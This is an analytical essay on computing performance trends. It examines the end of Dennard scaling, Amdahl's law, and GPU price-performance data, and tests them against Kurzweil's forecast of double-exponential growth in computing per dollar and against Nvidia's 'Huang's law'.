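A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures from Dennard and colleagues imply that, in a hot chip, leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Lowering the threshold by three-tenths of a volt would therefore multiply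 the leakage in every idle transistor by about a thousand.

For fast processors, they placed the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004 and ran at about 1 to 1.2 volts. Leakage had by then become a significant part of total power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have made a chip of the same speed use more power overall, because the added leakage would have exceeded the savings in switching energy. The gate's insulator had also become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it, and chipmakers couldn't keep thinning it without a new material.

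Dennard scaling broke down over several years, so writers date its end anywhere from 2003 to 2007. Measurements of power per unit of area suggest that it had almost completely stopped by 2012.

Clock speed was the first of the measures here to slow, and its growth has come closest to stopping. The clock sets how many steps a processor takes each second, and power rises in proportion to its speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) charted both from 1985 and found that each had grown exponentially for years and then reached a plateau. The first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, according to González's *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). By 2007, IBM was selling a chip that ran at 4.7 gigahertz, more than 6,000 times as fast. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in bursts.

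### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers still had more transistors to use every few years. Since they couldn't run one processor much faster, they put several, called cores, on the same chip. The turning point may have been May 2004, when Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on multicore designs, according to Preshing on Programming's *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* (2012).

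Dennard and colleagues calculated that a modest cut in voltage would let a chipmaker fit four times as many processors on a chip when moving from the 65-nanometre to the 32-nanometre generation, with the same total power and each processor about 32% faster. Two generations of ideal scaling would have doubled each processor's speed. Most of the gain would now have to come from using four processors at once.

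Designers were also running out of ways to speed up a single core. A modern core works on dozens of instructions at once, so it must predict which way the program will go at each "branch", a point where the next step depends on an earlier result. With 60 instructions in progress, about 15 will be branches. To get all 15 right 90% of the time, the core must predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time. When a prediction is wrong, the core discards work it has already spent energy on. Tests on one Intel chip found that about 19% of instructions were wasted this way.

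More cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law, which began with an argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl in 1967, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the running time can be shared equally among n processors and the rest has to run on one, then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/n).

A program that takes 100 minutes on one processor and is 95% parallel has five minutes of work that cannot be divided among processors. With 8 processors, the other 95 minutes shrink to about 12, so the program finishes in about 17 minutes, about 6 times as fast. With 64 processors it takes about 6.5 minutes, about 15 times as fast, and with 1,024 it takes about 5.1 minutes. Adding processors can never bring the time below five minutes, so the program can never run more than 20 times as fast as it did on one.

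Real programs speed up less than Amdahl's law predicts. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, points out that the formula assumes processors share the work equally and lose no time to coordination. Two of the early supercomputers he lists had 512 processors each. On a standard test, the Fujitsu machine reached 29% of its theoretical speed and the Intel machine only 3%, equivalent to about 15 processors running at full speed.

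Amdahl's law limits how quickly a computer can finish one fixed job. It matters much less for thousands of separate jobs, or for a job in which nearly every step can happen at once. Graphics and AI calculations are largely of that kind, which helps explain why chips built for them kept improving after progress in ordinary processors had slowed.

### Single-program performance

John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, tracked how quickly the best processors ran a set of ordinary programs. The Florida State University slides reproduce their growth rates. The doubling times here follow from those rates:

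| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1980s | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Growth in processor speed did accelerate, but in the 1980s. Hennessy and Patterson credit this to better processor designs, especially simpler instruction sets that let a chip finish more instructions in a given time. They attribute the slowdown after 2003 to the end of Dennard scaling and to the limited number of instructions a core can run at once. They add Amdahl's law as a cause from 2011 and the end of Moore's law as a cause from 2015.

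Hennessy and Patterson's figures imply that processors became at most about eight times as fast between 2003 and 2015, whereas the old rate of 52% a year would have made them about 150 times as fast.

The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. The test programs changed several times, so Hennessy and Patterson linked different versions with a scaling factor. After 2007, some software also split the test programs among several cores automatically, which makes the speed of a single core harder to judge and probably makes the later figures too high. Bill Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia gave a lower estimate in a talk that Preshing on Programming cites. He had predicted 19% a year but thought the actual figure was closer to 5%.

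The 3.5% figure is the least reliable in the table because it covers only about three years, when Intel was stuck on its 14-nanometre process. Such a short period could easily exaggerate a slowdown. Still, Hennessy's 2026 slides describe general-purpose processors as having "flatlined" since about 2012. Zhang's longer comparison of Intel and AMD processors also found slowing growth, with single-core scores rising more slowly than either an exponential or his own modified Moore's law.

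The National Research Council's committee set these charts beside Kurzweil's and accepted that computer performance had grown exponentially throughout the twentieth century. It wrote that optimists expected his trend to continue, while pessimists worried that single processors and the usual way of making silicon chips were reaching their limits. The committee said its job was "to prove the optimists correct". But in its summary, it said that exponential growth in single-processor performance had ended and that the industry should move to parallel computing.

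Kurzweil could reply that parallel processors are the next S-curve. That is a fair defense of his law, but it means that the faster growth after 2003 had to come from something other than the processor that runs an ordinary program, and that programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit. Adding processors hasn't fully restored the old trend even in supercomputers, which use enormous numbers of them. Zhang found that the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers was falling further and further behind Moore's law.

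### Computations per joule

Once heat limits a chip, its speed depends on how many calculations it can do per unit of energy. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The slower rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 over a decade, compared with about 83 at the earlier rate.

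The physics of scaling predicts such a slowdown. With a new generation every two years and k at 1.4, ideal Dennard scaling halves the energy of each switching operation about every 1.3 years. If the voltage stays fixed, halving takes four years. The measured 2.6 years lies between the two, which is plausible because designers could also save energy by other means, such as turning off unused parts of the chip.

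Zhang doubted how regular the original trend had been, because it relied on only about 20 data points for the three decades after 1980. That is a reasonable objection to the precision of the 1.57-year figure, but efficiency gains still slowed later, and his more recent data showed them slowing further.

AMD did much better for a while. It reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years, and Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had exceeded its target. But the target was for typical use, in which a laptop is idle much of the time, so AMD could make large gains by cutting the power its chips drew while idle. Koomey expects such savings to run out, after which efficiency will again depend on the power a chip uses while working.

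Chips that work almost constantly allow less of that kind of saving. In his 2026 slides, Hennessy noted that the arithmetic speed of graphics processors was still rising but their speed per watt was rising more slowly, so part of each new chip's extra speed came from drawing more power.

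## How much computing a dollar buys

Kurzweil's law is about computing per dollar, which other chips could have kept growing, so the slowdown in ordinary processors doesn't refute it. His 2024 book gives figures for checking his 2005 formula.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

The double exponential formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a 220,000-fold rise in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023, or about one doubling a year. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, or an average of one doubling every 1.34 years. The reported growth was therefore smaller than the formula's by a factor of about 20.

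Actual growth also fell short of a weaker forecast that assumes no acceleration after 2005. The formula gives a doubling time of 1.13 years for 2005. At that constant rate, a dollar would have bought about 60,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005.

The level was also lower than forecast. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil gave the latest value on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar. In his 2024 TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, he gave it as 130 billion and attributed it to "a Google computer". By either figure, $1,000 bought a little over 10¹⁴ calculations per second, while the forecast for 2023 was 10¹⁶, about 75 times as much. The formula had predicted that the level he reported would be reached in 2017. At one doubling every 1.34 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations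 per second in about 2031.

The forecast was further off on how much computing $1,000 buys than on how fast that amount grows, because the formula starts from a higher figure. Kurzweil's 2024 figures imply that $1,000 bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2005, roughly a quarter of what the formula gives for that year. Inflation explains some of this gap, since the newer chart uses 2023 dollars and US consumer prices rose by about 56% between 2005 and 2023. If the forecast's $1,000 was in 2005 dollars, the shortfall in 2023 was a little under 50-fold.

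Kurzweil told Science Friday that his chart showed "an absolutely straight line" and that computing had made "the same shift in exponential terms every year". That describes steady exponential growth, not a double exponential. His own end points do show a slight upward bend, since he put the 1939 value at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar:

| Average doubling time | 1939–2005 | 2005–2023 |
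|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

The formula's forecasts were inaccurate, although it matched the years he had fitted it to. Still, a fall from 1.6 years to 1.3 would count as mild acceleration by the doubling-time test, if the machines at the start and end of the period were comparable.

Kurzweil's 2005 book also contained a less ambitious forecast. Its main text predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the formula in its appendix gives nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ by 2030, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Even to reach 10¹⁷ by 2032, the computing that $1,000 buys would have to double about every 11 months from 2023.

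In the radio interview, Kurzweil gave an easier target. He said that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, that he expected this in 2029, and that "we're right on that track". If he meant a trillion per dollar, the trend in the chart could reach that target on time by doubling every two years, without accelerating.

### Number formats

For each year plotted, Kurzweil's chart uses "the leading computer of that year", as he describes it in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. Which machine leads, and by how much, depends on the number format.

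Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, shows how much this matters. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists its price as $30,603 and gives the 8-bit speed and the higher of the two 16-bit speeds below. The other two speeds come from Nvidia's specifications:

| H100 arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Operations per second for $1,000 |
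|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 3,958 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit, skipping zeros | 1,979 | 6.5 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit | 989 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The values in the top two rows apply only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Many calculations don't meet that condition. The highest value in the table is about 60 times the lowest, for the same chip at the same price. Only the top row comes close to the level on Kurzweil's chart.

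The H100 is a poor buy for 32-bit work, so number format does not account for a 60-fold gain in Kurzweil's chart. The same post lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, at 82.58 trillion operations per second. The post labels this as the card's 8-bit speed, but it is the 32-bit speed. At 32 bits, $1,000 spent on gaming cards bought about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, and Kurzweil's figure is only about 2.6 times higher.

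If his 2023 machine used a short number format and his 2005 machine a 32-bit one, measuring both at 32 bits would cut the 11,200-fold gain to about 4,300-fold. The doubling time since 2005 would then be about 1.5 years, close to the 1.6 years before 2005.

### Three independent series

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how much speed a dollar buys in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once. It merged two existing lists of GPUs, removed duplicates and dropped models from before 2006 because it could not verify their speeds. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It then divided each one's theoretical 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend to the results.

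In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They used the launch prices they could find, without adjusting for inflation. They also used theoretical speeds, but counted the special circuits for AI arithmetic as soon as Nvidia introduced them for a given format.

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, a newer Epoch AI series divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers spent in constant 2025 dollars. Popular chips therefore count for more. The series also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

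| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Same list, best value each month (57 GPUs) | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Same list, GPUs used in AI research (26 GPUs) | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Same list, 16-bit speeds (91 GPUs) | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
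| Epoch AI, chips sold, 2023–2025, adjusted for format | 49% | 1.7 years |

All these rates are slower than the one Kurzweil reports. The two 32-bit estimates are almost identical, although one covers mostly AMD, Intel and Nvidia products of every kind and the other covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips, so a 32-bit doubling time of about two and a half years is fairly convincing.

Older estimates varied more. Epoch AI lists earlier GPU studies with 32-bit doubling times ranging from 1.5 to 4.4 years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years for hardware at the 95th percentile of price-performance, with no sign of slowing by early 2017. Some of the spread comes from small samples. One 16-bit estimate of 1.8 years was based on nine data points.

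### Why Kurzweil's chart rises faster

The row for the best value each month is the closest to Kurzweil's method, since he also picks the leading machine. Its doubling time is still more than twice as long as his. Number format explains only part of the gap, and the switch from ordinary computers to GPUs and similar chips probably explains a larger part.

Kurzweil's figures imply that a dollar, at 2023 prices, bought about 12 million calculations per second in 2005. In 2006, Nvidia released the GeForce 8800 GTX, a $600 gaming card that did about 346 billion 32-bit operations per second. That is around 380 million per 2023 dollar, or thirty times the 2005 figure. The comparison overstates the card's advantage, because the card needed a computer around it and could run few programs other than graphics. Still, a chart that switched from ordinary computers to GPUs at any point after 2006 would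 include most of that thirtyfold gain, which a chart of GPUs alone would leave out.

If the 11,200-fold gain includes a factor of 30 from the switch and 2.6 from shorter formats, a gain of about 140-fold remains. Over the 17 years from 2006 to 2023, that is one doubling about every 2.4 years, nearly the same as in the GPU series. This reconstruction is rough because Kurzweil didn't give the number format in his talk or interview, but it suggests that the two sets of figures are compatible.

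Kurzweil could fairly count the switch as progress, since buyers with suitable work did get the extra speed, but it was a one-time gain. Each kind of chip improves at about half the pace on his chart, which doubles every 1.34 years. The chart can keep that pace only if buyers keep switching to new kinds of chip that bring similar gains.

### Data-centre chips and the jump of 2025

The 16-bit growth rate in Del Sozzo and colleagues also includes a one-time gain. Nvidia's GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the series uses their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. 16-bit speed rose roughly tenfold when Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and specialised AI circuits in 2017. A straight line fitted through 18 years of data spreads that jump over the whole period.

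The 32-bit rate has a similar complication. After 2020, it uses the speed of TensorFloat-32, an Nvidia format with the range of a 32-bit number but the precision of a 16-bit one. Without that format, the 32-bit trend would be slower.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise estimates that mix number formats within one trend. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes very rapid growth in GPU speed, but its recent versions compare older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Gains from using fewer bits can't continue for long, because few bits are left to remove after 4.

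Rising prices offset part of the gain in speed. Across the data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed rose by 62.3% a year, but launch prices rose by 14.8%, leaving 40.8% growth in speed per dollar. Prices of the fastest models rose faster, by 22.7% a year. Customers also gained less if they needed arithmetic that Nvidia was not prioritising. Among GPUs with few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, 64-bit speed per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year, doubling every 14 years.

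Adjusting for inflation makes less difference than the choice of number format. In Epoch AI's series of chips sold, computing per dollar grew 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it. Adjusting the prices in Del Sozzo and colleagues for inflation of about 2.5% a year would shorten their 16-bit doubling time from 2.0 years to about 1.9.

The series for chips sold offers the strongest evidence of recent acceleration. Its doubling time is 1.7 years, well below the 2.5 years that Epoch AI found for 2006–2021. But the newer series covers only AI chips, and it counts gains from shorter number formats that a 32-bit measure leaves out. The more comparable group in the older data, GPUs used in AI research, had a doubling time of 2.1 years (margin of error 1.5 to 3.1). The margin for the newer series is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

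Growth within those three years was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products made up nearly 80% of spending. The series contains one change of generation, and the estimate depends on where the period starts and ends. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year rather than 49%.

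A longer comparison avoids some of that problem. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which reached customers in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. This averages one doubling every 1.7 years, the same as the fitted rate for 2023–2025. Two chips make a crude trend, but the matching rates give no reason to think that AI hardware was improving faster at the end of that period than earlier.

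The adjustment for number format isn't perfect. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, another chip of the same generation, does about 3.1 times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. On a measure that multiplies speed by bits, it therefore scores about 55% higher at 4 bits, even though each number carries half as much information.

These studies fitted straight lines on a logarithmic chart, which assume a constant growth rate and so can't show whether growth gradually sped up or slowed down. Nagy and colleagues had fitted the earlier record with a curve whose growth rate could change. The straight lines do show that growth since the mid-2000s has been far slower than the one doubling a year in Kurzweil's formula.

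### Memory and storage

The arithmetic speed a dollar buys has grown much faster than the memory it buys. In the data-centre GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory size per dollar rose by 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the chip, by 7.8%. At those rates, they double in about eight and nine years respectively. From 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed per dollar would have grown about 470-fold, but memory size per dollar less than fivefold and bandwidth per dollar less than fourfold.

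Slower progress in moving data limits how much real programs gain. Suppose a job on a 2007 GPU spent 90 minutes on arithmetic and 10 minutes moving data, one after the other. On hardware of the same cost in 2025, the arithmetic would take about 12 seconds, but moving the data would still take more than two and a half minutes. The whole job would finish about 36 times as fast, even though the arithmetic alone would run 470 times as fast.

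In 2016, Nvidia began equipping its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which is faster because it has a much wider connection to the chip. The size of this memory grew by about 32% a year, much faster than the size of the older kind. But the GPUs that used it were so expensive that the advantage almost disappeared when Del Sozzo and colleagues divided by price.

Memory also lags behind in other data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory capacity and bandwidth per chip each doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the "memory wall".

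The price per unit of storage for ordinary computers also fell more slowly than it once had, most clearly for hard disks. If the price of a disk stayed constant, the slowdown in capacity growth reported in the Florida State University slides implies that disk storage once became about 29% cheaper each year and later less than 5% cheaper. Flash memory replaced disks in many computers, so the decline in buyers' overall storage costs didn't slow as sharply.

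Kurzweil's law covers information technology generally, and the memory and storage series that Nagy and colleagues tested had accelerated along with processing. Since then, processing, memory and storage have improved at different rates, so a measure based on arithmetic alone overstates what a dollar buys.

### Official price indexes

Statistical agencies measure computing prices in different ways, and economists have argued over whether their figures exaggerated a slowdown in the fall of prices. The US producer price index, which tracks what manufacturers charge, showed semiconductor prices falling quickly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and barely falling after that. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel thought much of the slowdown was a measurement error.

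The problem arises because the index is a "matched-model" index, which follows the price of the same product over time to avoid confusing changes in price with changes in quality. Suppose a company sells a processor for $300 and then releases one twice as fast at the same price. If it cuts the price of the old processor to $150, the index records a 50% fall. If it keeps the old one at $300 until customers stop buying it, the index records no fall, although a dollar now buys twice the speed.

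Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that Intel changed how it priced processors during the 2000s. It had once cut the prices of older processors when it released better ones, but later kept list prices much steadier. They proposed estimating prices from the performance of chips instead, a method called hedonic pricing, and found that quality-adjusted prices had continued to fall rapidly.

Epoch AI estimates that the H100, an AI chip, cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a decline of about 7% a year. But buyers in 2025 got more than twice as much performance per dollar as buyers in 2023, mainly by choosing newer chips, so an index that followed only the H100's price would miss most of the improvement.

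Kenneth Flamm, an economist who also worked on the Nvidia study with Del Sozzo, agreed that quality adjustment matters but concluded that the slowdown was real. He pointed to slower improvement in the cost of making chips and in the performance of new ones.

Data on single-program speed support Flamm on this point. If the price of a new processor stayed constant, Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates imply that the cost of a given speed fell by 34% a year from 1986 to 2003 but only 19% a year from 2003 to 2011. An index that counted extra cores in full would show a faster fall, even though many programs can't use them all. So the official index probably overstated a real slowdown for processors.

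*Progress of computing* (2023) raises the same doubt about computing more broadly, and compares it with telecommunications, where researchers had found similar problems. If official statistics miss falling prices, they also understate how much computing the economy produces. Nothing in this dispute supports the double exponential, though, because Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that prices had kept falling quickly, not that they were falling ever faster.

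### Shortages and profit margins

A price index also reflects changes unrelated to technology. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and about two and a half times as much as Nvidia's newer GB300. But Google designs its chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, the measured price-performance of its chips would double without any improvement in the chips.

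Shortages reduce how much computing a dollar buys. Memory became scarce and more expensive from late 2025 into 2026, as manufacturers moved production towards the memory that AI servers need. This can raise a server's cost even if its processors stay the same. Epoch AI's series grows 49% a year, so a 49% rise in the price of a given amount of computing would cancel a year's progress.

That series ends in 2025, so it can't show how much the shortage offset the gains from better chips. It also gives each chip except the H100 a single price over time and leaves out the rest of the server, so it would miss some price rises even if it continued. Rental prices respond faster, because a cloud company can charge more per hour for an old GPU when demand exceeds supply and less when new chips arrive.

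Such swings matter to anyone buying computing, and a long shortage would break Kurzweil's trend, since he measures how much computing money can buy. But they can reverse within a few years. Disk prices jumped after floods closed factories in Thailand in 2011, then fell once production recovered. A rise in chip prices during 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the technology has reached a limit, and the rapid gains of 2025 are weak evidence that it has started to accelerate.

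## Where the gains in AI chips came from and how much room is left

The trend in Kurzweil's chart can keep its pace only if there is another switch like the one to GPUs, or if AI chips improve faster than they have so far.

### The paradigm argument

The 2023 forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil's law against the slow growth rates in recent studies. It argues that a short record covers only one paradigm, in this case GPUs, and so measures a single S-curve, possibly after it has begun to flatten, whereas a long record covers several. The post fits a double exponential to Kurzweil's chart and gets a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023. On that trend, it projects that a dollar will buy roughly 1,000 times as much computing by 2030, compared with ten times as much under exponential growth.

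The thousandfold figure is too high even for his own curve. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of about 185, and Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives about 260. When a commenter asked how the curve could yield 1,000, the author replied that he had estimated it by eye and would guess at least 100.

His claim that the trend still held in 2023 has a similar problem. He added one new point to the chart, an AMD gaming card that cost $270 and performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, less than 1% of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year. The chart is logarithmic and covers about twenty powers of ten, so a point two powers of ten below the curve can still look close to it.

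Growth since then has followed the slower forecast. In Epoch AI's data on chips sold, computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. That is almost exactly the pace needed for a tenfold gain by 2030. The post's doubling time would have produced nearly an eightfold gain over the same period.

One commenter, a former chip designer, tested the claim over a longer period. He used a list of record machines and found that a hundredfold gain in computing per dollar took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012, which implies doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. These figures are rough because the list mixes very different machines. But the list starts with a system built from Intel processors and ends with a GPU, so the author can't dismiss the slowdown as the flattening of one S-curve.

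Other commenters asked why anyone should expect a double exponential, since transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The author answered that his chart measures price as well as speed, and that larger production runs could make chips cheaper without making them faster. That is possible, but manufacturing costs can fall only so far, and a one-time drop in price would not keep shortening the doubling time.

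He also conceded that the trend might have ended in 2023 if no new paradigm arrived. That condition makes the argument hard to test, because a believer can explain any slowdown by saying the next paradigm is late. Its defenders could make it testable by committing to a measure and a deadline. A doubling time that lengthened from one paradigm to the next would count against acceleration, as the chip designer's figures do. An old technology levelling off for a decade with nothing to replace it would count against even steady exponential growth.

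GPUs use the same kind of silicon transistor as the processors they displaced, so by Kurzweil's own definition the last change of paradigm was the move to integrated circuits in the 1960s. In his 2005 book he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next, but no such computer does ordinary commercial work today. This doesn't refute him yet, because silicon chips are still improving. One commenter also pointed out that earlier successors looked impractical until people needed them. In the meantime, the growth has to come from better use of silicon.

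### Why GPUs are fast at AI

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, mostly multiplies and adds. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Doing this for a whole layer of neurons and many inputs amounts to multiplying two grids of numbers, or matrices. The pairs of numbers to multiply are set in advance, and most of the multiplications don't depend on each other, so thousands of simple circuits can work at once without the branch prediction that an ordinary processor core needs.

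An ordinary processor core uses most of its energy to fetch, decode and schedule instructions and to move data. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), put the energy used by one instruction on such a core at about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the instruction adds two 16-bit whole numbers, the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

A GPU spreads this overhead by sending the same instruction to many arithmetic units at once. Nvidia also introduced instructions that each do more arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data costs a GPU about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does:

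| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Share of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply and add | 1.5 pJ | 5% |
| Four-part multiply and add | 6 pJ | 17% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 79% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 84% |

The share of energy spent on arithmetic rose about seventeenfold from the top row to the bottom. It can't do so again, because eliminating the remaining overhead would save only 16% of the energy.

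Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores, in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiply-add operations, so the circuit did 64 of them per clock cycle.

Matrix multiplication also reuses its data. The two 4 × 4 matrices contain 32 numbers, and the circuit uses each one four times. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices uses each number 1,000 times. This reuse saves energy because reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much as multiplying it by another.

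Simpler control also frees space on the chip. According to Hennessy's 2026 slides, control circuits take up 30% of an Intel processor core but only 2% of Google's second-generation TPU, a chip designed for neural networks.

A chipmaker can switch to matrix circuits only once. In 2017, Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of theoretical speeds. Matrix circuits had given Nvidia a large lead, but once both companies had them, further gains had to come from other changes.

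### Huang's law and the thousandfold gain

Huang's law began as a comparison with Moore's law. In a 2018 speech quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law implied a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain in five years requires a doubling every 18 months, a rate Moore said he never gave. His rate was a doubling every two years, which produces less than a sixfold gain in five years.

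The best-known evidence for Huang's law is a chart of how fast a single Nvidia chip can run a finished neural network. It rises from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100, a thousandfold gain in about ten years. Dally divided the gain into four factors. He updated them a year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), to include the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. The last column divides his later factors by his earlier ones:

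| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger chip area | not counted | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 4.8 |

The factors in each column multiply to the total gain, apart from rounding in the second column, where the speeds themselves give a 5,000-fold gain. In the last column, the B200 is five times as fast as the H100, but a factor of four comes from halving the length of the numbers and doubling the area of silicon. Better manufacturing contributes a factor of 1.2, and complex instructions and sparsity add no further gain.

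Speed on this chart doubled about once a year from 2012 to 2024. The doubling time would have been 1.6 years without the shorter numbers, and 2.3 years if sparsity and the larger chip area were also excluded. Speed rose 5,000-fold but energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, because the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

Dally's split probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about eleven times as many as the K20X, and Nvidia needed the extra transistors to build its matrix circuits. A gain that Dally attributes to design may therefore have depended on Moore's law.

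The gain credited to number formats also depends on how it is counted. The Next Platform, a trade publication, counted the move from 32 to 8 bits as a fourfold gain, because the numbers are a quarter as long, and attributed a hundredfold gain to architecture. Dally counted the same move as sixteenfold, because the usual method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. By his figures, an 8-bit whole-number multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules, about a sixteenth of the 3.1 picojoules used by a 32-bit one. Both accounts reach the same thousandfold total.

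These gains are finite, however people count them. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would reach 1 bit, which can represent only two values. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that halving the number of bits usually doubles a matrix circuit's speed, so the last two halvings would give about a fourfold gain, or two years of progress at the pace of Huang's law.

Loss of accuracy could end the move to shorter numbers sooner. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If designers space them evenly, as in whole numbers, rounding can change a value by up to 33%. Dally showed that spacing them by equal ratios reduces the largest error to 9%. Nvidia has also tested giving each small group of numbers its own scale, so that the 16 values cover that group's range. These methods make 4-bit numbers more useful, but a 2-bit number would have only four possible values.

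### Signs that the easy gains are running out

Huang's law looks much less exceptional when chips are compared using the same number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They calculated that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU grew by 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 1.32 years. That is slightly slower than the growth in speed of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, even though Nvidia introduced 16-bit and matrix circuits during this period.

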